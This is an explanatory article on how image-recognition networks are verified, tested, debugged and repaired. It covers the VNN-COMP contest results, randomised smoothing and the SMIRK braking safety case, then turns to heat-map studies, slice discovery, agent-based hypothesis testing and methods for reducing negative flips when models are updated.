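VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run verification programs on the same problems at equal hardware cost. A program settles a property by proving it or finding a counterexample within a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

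Verification of small networks has become much faster. According to Ladner and colleagues, checking the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

The overall share of 94% overstates performance on object recognition, because almost a third of the properties concern tiny networks that classify sentences. The winner settled 580 of 735 properties, or 79%, on the six sets of image problems in the table.

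| Network | Average time limit | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million weights | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced version of the YOLO detector | 5 minutes | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million weights | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, up to 3.8 million weights | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
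| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 weights | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million weights | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its size, the operations it contains, and how much the input is allowed to change. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they were harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. These percentages do not estimate how many ordinary photographs a program could handle, because the designers of several sets removed the easiest cases.

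The traffic sign results show that accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. The three networks correctly classified 82% to 96% of German road signs. Each was checked against 15 of the 45 properties, so each must have had at least six counterexamples. The permitted changes ranged from 1 to 15 brightness levels.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. One such network, tested on small photographs in ten categories, labeled 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the label was correct and provably stable under changes of two brightness levels. For a similar network trained for changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

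Verification programs can contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from one program, 58 from another and one from the winner. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of this set had already removed every image for which they found a counterexample. The contest therefore can't show whether the extra proofs are sound. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

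### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks of any size because it never looks inside them. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them all and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this label cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than

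R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels under noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The formula comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the changed image. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of length r lowers the winning label's score from Φ⁻¹(p₁) to Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ standard deviations. If there are only two labels, the winner keeps its majority for any shift shorter than r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), the length at which this worst-case score reaches zero.

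For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the winning label has a probability of 99%. Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of that size could take one colour value in one pixel from 0 to full brightness. But a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change spread evenly over all of them could alter each by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

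The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the network's answer on the original image, and it is statistical because the program has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of noisy copies. Noise also makes recognition harder. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the photographs.

### Proofs for rotation, size and brightness

Small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of the changes that cause recognisers to fail in use. A shadow, for example, can darken a pixel from 240 to 80, a change of 160 levels. If a proof allowed every pixel to change that much, it would have to cover images in which the object had vanished, so the property to be proved would be false.

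It is better to describe the change by its cause, such as dimming. In the two-pixel example, multiplying both pixels by a factor k gives h₁ = 10k, h₂ = 0 and a score of 10k − 3, so the label stays the same for every k above 0.3. Dimming to half brightness moves each pixel by 2.5, more than the ε of 2 at which the pixel-by-pixel property failed, but the proof succeeds because the two pixels have to change together.

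Rotation in the image plane and changes in size also have one parameter each, but pixel values depend on it in a more complicated way. A simple method calculates each pixel's lowest and highest values over a small range of angles, then carries these intervals through the network. The intervals again ignore how pixels change together, so the range has to be very small. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) obtained tighter results in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* by bounding each pixel's value with a linear function of the angle.

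MetaRoom, another set of problems in the 2026 contest, shows how narrow the ranges can be. It uses detailed 3-D scans of indoor scenes to calculate how an image changes when a robot's camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The winner settled 99 of 100 properties, proving 93. However, a typical property covered movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025° in either direction. With ranges that small, covering one metre would take 50,000 proofs and a full turn 720,000.

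To show an object rotated in depth, a program needs information beyond the original picture, such as a scan or a 3-D model. Some researchers use another network to generate the changed images. In one contest problem, one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the task is to determine whether the two distances agree. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one unsettled. Such a proof covers only the pictures that the first network can generate, so the problem of specifying which pictures to cover becomes one of building a network that generates them.

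### How many test images are enough

A statistical test needs no specification beyond a person's label for each image. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of p and the test images are independent. The chance that it gets n images right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, n must be large enough to make this chance at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

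To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs to test 29,956 images (about 30,000) without a single failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of images needed is about 3/p, where p is the error rate. If the team allows one failure, it needs about 47,400 images.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces 10,000 in under 17 minutes.

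Independence is the assumption that fails most often. Thirty thousand frames at ten per second are 50 minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the frames come in clips of 100, and the system gets each clip either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test contains 300 independent observations. It then supports a limit of about 1%, which is a hundred times weaker than if every frame were independent.

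Changed conditions weaken the result because the limit applies only to the mixture of images in the test. Suppose that 1% of the 30,000 images were taken at dusk. Labelling all 300 of them correctly shows only that the error rate at dusk is below about 1%. If half of the images in winter are taken at dusk, the overall error rate could be around 0.5%, which is fifty times the original limit.

An updated model is a different program, so the old result does not apply to it. Even if its average accuracy is higher, it may produce negative flips, which are images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Testing repeated updates also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A version with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, but if a team tries 20 such versions, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same images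 does not solve this, because the team may choose a version that does well on those images by chance.

All of this applies equally to a rule-based recogniser. However, a programmer can sometimes show by reading the code which inputs an edit cannot affect. Retraining a network, by contrast, usually changes every weight, although some repair methods guarantee the result for chosen inputs.

### SMIRK: combining the evidence

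A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar indicates a collision within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, then rejects objects that don't resemble the training images.

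The argument covers SMIRK only on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The team turned the general requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, into measurable targets for the recogniser. It also wrote requirements for the training data, such as the angles and distances the images had to cover, and had reviewers inspect the documents. The method it followed, AMLAS, calls for 34 pieces of evidence. The team relied on testing the network rather than on formal proofs, because testing was much more mature.

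The table gives the main results on 208,884 images that the team had kept separate from training.

| Target | Limit | YOLO alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

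YOLO alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector fixed this but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Over 90% of the additional misses at all distances involved one figure, a male construction worker, perhaps because work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. The written requirement in the last row allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the team judged the results against 3%. The complete system meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

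The images come from 1,848 simulated walks by only three figures, plus 40 runs with cubes and pyramids, so the evidence is weaker than the number of images makes it look. They can establish a low error rate for those three figures in that simulator, but they provide little evidence about the error rate for any other figure.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity each time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one case, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and braking hardly reduced the car's speed of 16 m/s. A recogniser can therefore meet its target even when the car hits a pedestrian.

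In 13 scenarios with other objects, and 13 repeats with slightly altered numbers, SMIRK never braked by mistake. Even if these had been 26 independent random trials, they would show only that the rate of false braking is below about 11%.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Carmakers now have guidance on such arguments in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in an unusual pose.

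ISO sets no general error rate or number of test images because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must build an assurance argument for each project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should base the AI system's safety requirements on, including the system's functions, the range of inputs it will receive, safety analyses and weaknesses found in use. Developers must also check the quality and coverage of their data and monitor the system on the road, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes.

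Under the guidance, a retrained model should be validated and approved again before release. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), if a target is not met, developers may need to adjust the requirements, which can also mean changing the safety concept of the surrounding system.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. SMIRK's 93% target illustrates the gap. The team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked in the simulator, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions.

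## Experiments on finding the cause of an error

When a rule-based recogniser misses a ball, an engineer can print the result of every test and see which tests it failed. This only partly identifies the cause, because a ball in half-shadow and a half-hidden ball fail the same tests. A network has no such tests, so the engineer has to infer what in its weights or training images led to the wrong answer.

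A correlate of failure tends to be present when the recogniser is wrong, but it is a cause only if changing it alone would change the answer. Suppose a network misses most balls photographed in the evening. The cause could be dim light or the dark jerseys that teams wear for evening matches. An engineer can tell which by photographing the same scene again with brighter lamps and nothing else changed.

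### How heat maps work

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by its estimated influence on the answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which a label's score changes as the pixel changes. This method can miss an important pixel. For example, a network might compute the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from a single pixel x. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though blacking out the pixel would lower the score to 0.

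Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides up the score, working backwards from the output and giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Suppose a score of 10 comes from two units, which contribute 6 and 4. The first unit got two-thirds of its input from pixel A and one-third from pixel B, so A receives 4 and B receives 2. The second got a quarter of its input from B and the rest from pixel C, so B receives 1 more and C receives 3. The final map gives A 4, B 3 and C 3, which add up to 10. These numbers account for the score the network gave, but they cannot be used to predict the score it would give without pixel A.

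### The copyright mark on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to compare two recognisers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a trained classifier that used SIFT features, and the other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

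The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the SIFT system's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, and no one had noticed for almost a decade.

When the researchers then removed the mark from the images, the SIFT system no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the SIFT system labelled it a horse. These edits established that the mark caused the SIFT system to answer "horse", which the heat map had only suggested.

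The recogniser at fault was therefore the one with engineered features. This does not show that networks are immune to such cues, because this network had already learned about horses from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. The network had also learned to use plain blue padding as evidence of an aeroplane. Its training images had to be square, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the border pixels, which were mostly blue around aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

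People who looked through heat maps for all 20 categories had missed the padding. The researchers found it with a program that groups similar heat maps, so a person can inspect a few groups rather than thousands of images. For the SIFT system's horse pictures, the program produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, copyright marks in upright pictures, and copyright marks in wide ones.

### Planting a known fault

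The horse case shows that heat maps can reveal a fault, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers train a network with a fault they have chosen and check whether the maps reveal it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested more than a dozen types of heat map using four kinds of planted fault.

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bird in the training images has sky behind it, and every dog has bamboo | The maps emphasised the background |
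| 10% of the training labels are wrong | The map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as when the network had learned the right label |
| Arbitrary numbers replace the trained weights, layer by layer from the output | Several types of map hardly changed |
| The network receives a kind of image it never trained on | Some maps looked like those from a suitable network |

The first fault was certainly present, because the network correctly sorted 97% of pictures that contained sky or bamboo but no animal. The third result is the most damaging for the types of map concerned, because a map cannot explain what the network learned if it stays the same after much of that learning is destroyed.

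The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Testers could not do this on a task where they did not already know the right answer.

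In the background experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert an engineer who did not know what to look for. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to judge bone age. In other versions, they replaced the tag with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

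The experimenters counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to images it had placed in other categories switched its answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time. They counted it as sound if every cue did this less than 10% of the time. They therefore knew the cause for certain before anyone looked at an explanation.

When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps for faulty networks marked it. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only X-rays without one, and on those X-rays the maps gave no clear sign of a fault. The maps also tended to mark the tag for networks whose answers did not depend on it, so they could wrongly suggest a fault. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

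A method called TCAV did somewhat better. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the method measures how sensitive the network's answer is to that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms. But it missed the blur, and it could detect the other cues only if the user thought to test for them.

Another 200 people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading cues and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

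| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty classifier, whose rating fell from 4 to 3, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations on unknown faults and argues that some methods may be effective after all.

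### Searching for slices

Heat maps explain one image at a time. Slice discovery searches a large labelled collection for groups of images, called slices, that have something in common and on which the recogniser does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this in three steps.

1. A model trained on images and text, such as CLIP, turns each image into a point. Similar images lie close together, and near phrases that describe them.
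2. The program groups points that are close together and have similar true and predicted labels. One group might contain balls in the shade that the recogniser labelled "no ball".
3. It takes the group's average position, subtracts the average position for the label, and looks for the phrase that fits best. Subtracting "ball" should ideally leave "shade".

The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they planted a known weak slice by making a subgroup rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or making the correct label coincide with something else. In some settings they used simulated recognisers, so that errors outside the planted slice would be random.

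Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods identified at most about 24%. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. On slices created by coincidence, a simple program that sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's grouping step.

A search that misses nearly two-thirds of planted slices can't establish that a recogniser has no slices beyond those the search finds. The slices it does find correlate with errors but may not reveal their cause. For example, if Domino reports that errors are concentrated among balls in the shade, the cause could still be the grass that usually grows there.

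Searching for errors also misses cues that happen to give the right answer. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) gives the example of a network that classifies every picture correctly by relying on something outside the object. The copyright mark was such a cue, since it helped the SIFT system label horses correctly. *Salient ImageNet* instead takes the five internal features that matter most for each label, whether or not they are associated with errors, and has people judge whether each one belongs to the object.

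### Rendering the suspected condition

An engineer who suspects that a particular condition causes an error can create that condition and test the recogniser under it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a program for doing this. The engineer supplies 3-D models of objects and backgrounds and lists the conditions to vary, such as pose, size or lighting. The program renders images with different combinations of these conditions, runs the recogniser on each image and reports where it fails. Because the engineer can vary one condition and hold the others fixed, the result can establish a cause, at least for rendered images.

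The researchers used it on ResNet-18, a common network trained on ImageNet. The network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and guessed that the network relied on the coffee. To test this, they filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher did all of this in less than a day.

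The experiment shows that the liquid affects the network's answer. The explanation based on ImageNet's photographs is plausible but untested, because testing it would require training another network on pictures of empty mugs.

Some faults appear only under a combination of conditions. The network was generally very accurate on an orange shown at twice its normal size, but failed when the orange appeared against one well-lit mountain background. Varying size and background separately would not have revealed this fault.

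To check whether the network's failures on renderings also occur in reality, the researchers chose ten renderings of each object, five that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated the scenes with real objects in a studio and photographed them. The network's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to render. The mug was also an awkward choice, because the network recognised it in only 13.4% of renderings even in an easy pose on a white background.

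Leclerc and colleagues did not plant any faults, so their experiments give no detection rate to compare with Domino's 36%. An engineer using 3DB can test only the conditions that someone has listed. Programmers face the same limit when they write contingencies.

### Agents that form and test hypotheses

A language model can now suggest the conditions. MAIA, an early agent of this kind, takes a question such as what a given unit in a network responds to. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), it proposes and tests hypotheses over several rounds before it answers.

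Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a stage in which the agent, SAIA, checks its own conclusion. SAIA looks at the images that a recogniser scores highest and guesses what they share. It then generates or edits images to test the guess, for example by changing the colour of a suit. Once it has a conclusion, it generates two new sets of images, one that should score high and one that should score low. If the recogniser's scores do not separate the two sets well enough, SAIA starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

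The researchers tested SAIA on 130 recognisers with planted dependences. Each recogniser combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score if some condition was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA's conclusions predicted the recognisers' scores better than the conclusions of MAIA and two other methods did. When the dependence was strong, a language model that compared the methods' descriptions with the planted dependence chose SAIA's about 60% of the time. SAIA did worse on unusual dependences, such as a detector that responded to aprons mainly when men wore them, possibly because assumptions built into its language model influenced its guesses.

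Ten further recognisers each had two planted conditions. SAIA identified both in four of the five cases where the recogniser required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The researchers think it stopped looking after finding one. Either-or conditions are also harder to test. If a detector accepts benches that are wooden or on a beach, replacing the beach behind a wooden bench changes nothing, so even a careful experiment can wrongly rule out a real cause.

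In tests on existing models, SAIA reported that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The edited images are good evidence of a cause if the editing changed only the feature being tested. The sets of newly generated images are weaker evidence, because pictures of people on crosswalks may differ from other street scenes in many ways besides the crosswalk. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable than current models, so an agent built today would probably find more.

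### Naming the features inside a network

Other researchers look for causes inside the network. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method that describes in words what each unit responds to, whereas earlier methods chose from a fixed list of labels. The researchers used it to find units that responded to text in images, and then reduced the errors these units caused. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise such descriptions over several rounds. The paper compares the results with those of an earlier method on six ImageNet categories, three of which depend heavily on cues outside the object. This comparison illustrates the method, but six categories are too few to measure how reliable it is.

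A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate them. It learns to rewrite the numbers from one layer as a longer list, nearly all zeros, from which the original numbers can be recovered. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for one thing a person can name. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the technique to DINOv2 and found that the resulting features performed competitively on images unlike the training data.

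Such a feature is easy to misname. Researchers usually look at the image patches where it is most active, but vision transformers mix information between patches, so the cause may lie in other patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced each feature back to the patches that drove it, which were often not the ones where it was most active. One feature seemed to stand for an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose. Inserting the driving patches into images controlled the feature better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

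A feature can be correctly named and still not cause the network's answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two tests on a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the image regions associated with selected features weakened the network's evidence for its answer more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features inside the network had much smaller effects and never changed the final answer. The image regions mattered, but no single feature was decisive, probably because the network held the same evidence in many places.

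Researchers can even extract if-then rules from a trained network. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method whose rules have the form "if unit 31 is at most 4.32 and unit 45 is at most 1.94, the image contains a 1". In earlier tests on handwritten digits, such rules were right 99.6% of the time when they applied, but the average rule covered only 60% of the relevant images. On a small YOLO detector, the figures were 74% and 32%. Combining several rules increased coverage considerably with almost no loss of precision. The rules show which internal values accompany a digit, but not the steps the network takes to reach its answer, even though they resemble rules a programmer would write.

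### Networks built to be inspected

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, that engineers should not rely on explanations added to a model after it is built. An explanation that matched the network in every case would be as complicated as the network, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. A heat map shows where the evidence lies but not how the network uses it. Rudin recommends building models whose actual reasoning people can follow, and disputes the usual assumption that such models must be less accurate.

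Prototype networks apply this idea to images. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, presented one called ProtoPNet. It learns typical parts for each species of bird, such as a patch of striped wing, and links each part to a patch of a training photograph. It compares a new image with these patches and adds up weighted similarity scores, so an engineer can see which comparisons led to a wrong answer. In identifying bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same type.

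The engineer can see that the network scored two patches as similar, but not why. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that image compression people barely notice could substantially change the similarity scores. Two wings might match because of their stripes or because of compression marks in both photographs. The cause of an error can therefore remain hidden in the part of the network that computes similarity.

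A concept bottleneck network first estimates a list of concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then works out the label from those estimates alone. If it names the wrong bird, the engineer can check whether an estimate was wrong or the network derived the wrong label from correct estimates. The engineer can also correct an estimate and see whether the answer changes, which directly tests whether that estimate caused the error. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues report error rates on bird species of 20% to 24%, depending on how they trained the network, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck networks were at least as accurate as the ordinary one. But someone has to label the concepts in the training images, which adds to the cost.

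The estimates may also carry information that their names do not suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe this problem, called leakage, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. For example, a network could learn to output 0.81 for "red wing" when it sees one species and 0.84 when it sees another, even if their wings are equally red. The later stage could then use this difference to distinguish the species, although it has nothing to do with wings. An engineer who read both numbers as "red" would look for the cause of an error in the wrong place.

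## Experiments on correcting a known error

When engineers know which images a network gets wrong, they usually collect and label more images like them, add them to the training data and train the network again. Because training lowers the average error over all the images, not the error on each one, retraining may correct the known failures but make the network wrong on images it used to get right.

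*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists other drawbacks. Training even a compact network such as SqueezeNet from scratch takes days or weeks, and the original images may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the existing network on a small set of new images, avoids both problems, but the network may forget what it learned from the original ones. Both methods also depend on settings such as how far each step moves the weights, so when a repair fails, the engineer can't tell whether the settings were wrong or no repair exists.

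### Counting negative flips

Average accuracy does not show this kind of damage. Suppose the old version of a network labels 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly (80%) and the retrained version labels 8,200 correctly (82%). If the retrained version mislabels 400 of the images that the old version got right, it still gets 7,600 of them right, so its other 600 correct labels must be corrections of the old version's errors. The 400 new errors are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is 400 / 10,000, or 4%.

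In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured this rate on ImageNet for several common kinds of update. The last column gives the rate with their remedy, focal distillation.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Negative flips | With focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 2.92% |
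| Twice as many training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 7.37% |

In the first row, only the random elements of training changed, such as the starting weights. If the two networks' errors had been unrelated, about 21% of the answers would have flipped from right to wrong (69.76% × 30.29%). The actual figure is much lower, but still amounts to about 3,200 of the 50,000 test images. A team that retrains from scratch to correct twenty images should expect a similar number of flips, even if the new images do no harm. Flips also occurred when training started from existing weights. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice on photographs of plants and animals, 7.77% of the answers flipped.

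Focal distillation adds a penalty to training whenever the new network's scores differ from the old one's. The penalty is six times as heavy for images that the old network got right, so training puts less pressure on the new network to copy old mistakes. With equal penalties for all images, the flip rate in the first row was 3.90% instead of 2.35%. Focal distillation slightly raised the new network's error, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the scores of 16 networks reduced the flip rate further, to 1.70% between one group of 16 and another, but it multiplies the computation by 16.

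Adding categories causes the most flips, and focal distillation helps least in that case. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute this partly to each new category narrowing the margin between the correct label's score and the next-highest score. Their method adds a fixed amount to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterwards. To classify images from the old categories correctly despite these raised scores, the network has to keep wider margins for them. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the network also learns from two other networks, the old version and one trained normally on all the categories. On ImageNet, the method cut the flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost no change in overall error, while the better of two versions of focal distillation reached 7.55%.

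An update can also make a network less robust on an image it still labels correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar kind of flip, in which the old network withstood small changes to an image and the new one does not.

### Retraining only the last layer

One way to limit the damage is to change less of the network. A classifier's last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. An engineer can freeze those earlier layers and retrain only the last one.

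For example, suppose a network has one feature for roundness and one for grass, each either 0 or 1, and outputs "ball" when roundness + 2 × grass − 2 is positive. A ball on grass scores 1, but a ball on gravel scores −1. The engineer refits the last layer on photographs in which half the balls lie on gravel and half the empty scenes show grass. The new rule might be 2 × roundness − 1, which is positive for every ball and negative for every empty scene.

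According to Ropinski and Kranz's *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2023 that this kind of retraining can correct a network's reliance on misleading cues. It works only if the frozen layers already compute a useful feature. If the network had no feature for roundness, for example, changing the weight it gives to grass would not let it recognize the ball on gravel.

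### Rewriting a rule inside the network

Sometimes a network makes an error because of how it represents part of a scene, such as a road under snow. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, correct this by changing one layer so that the network treats the snowy road as an ordinary one.

1. The engineer takes a photograph, such as a police van on a road, marks the road, and makes a copy in which a snow texture covers it.
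2. The program runs both pictures through the network. At the road's position, it records the numbers that enter the chosen layer for the snowy copy and the numbers that leave it for the original.
3. It changes the layer's weights so that the snowy input produces roughly the ordinary output. It limits the change to a single pattern of inputs, chosen to disturb other inputs as little as possible.

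The later layers then receive nearly the same numbers for a snowy road as for a bare one. Because the edit never uses the label "police van", it can help with other vehicles. The edit used only this one artificial example, yet it reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help.

The researchers checked for side effects on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which means three fewer images were classified correctly. They warn that the edit would be a bad idea if some category could be recognised only by its snow.

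The second test used CLIP, which labelled household objects "iPod" if someone stuck a piece of paper with that word on them. Rewriting the network to treat the word as blank paper corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning all the later layers corrected many of them but caused new ones. Some fine-tuned networks came to associate the word with the object in the training example, and some got worse at recognising real iPods.

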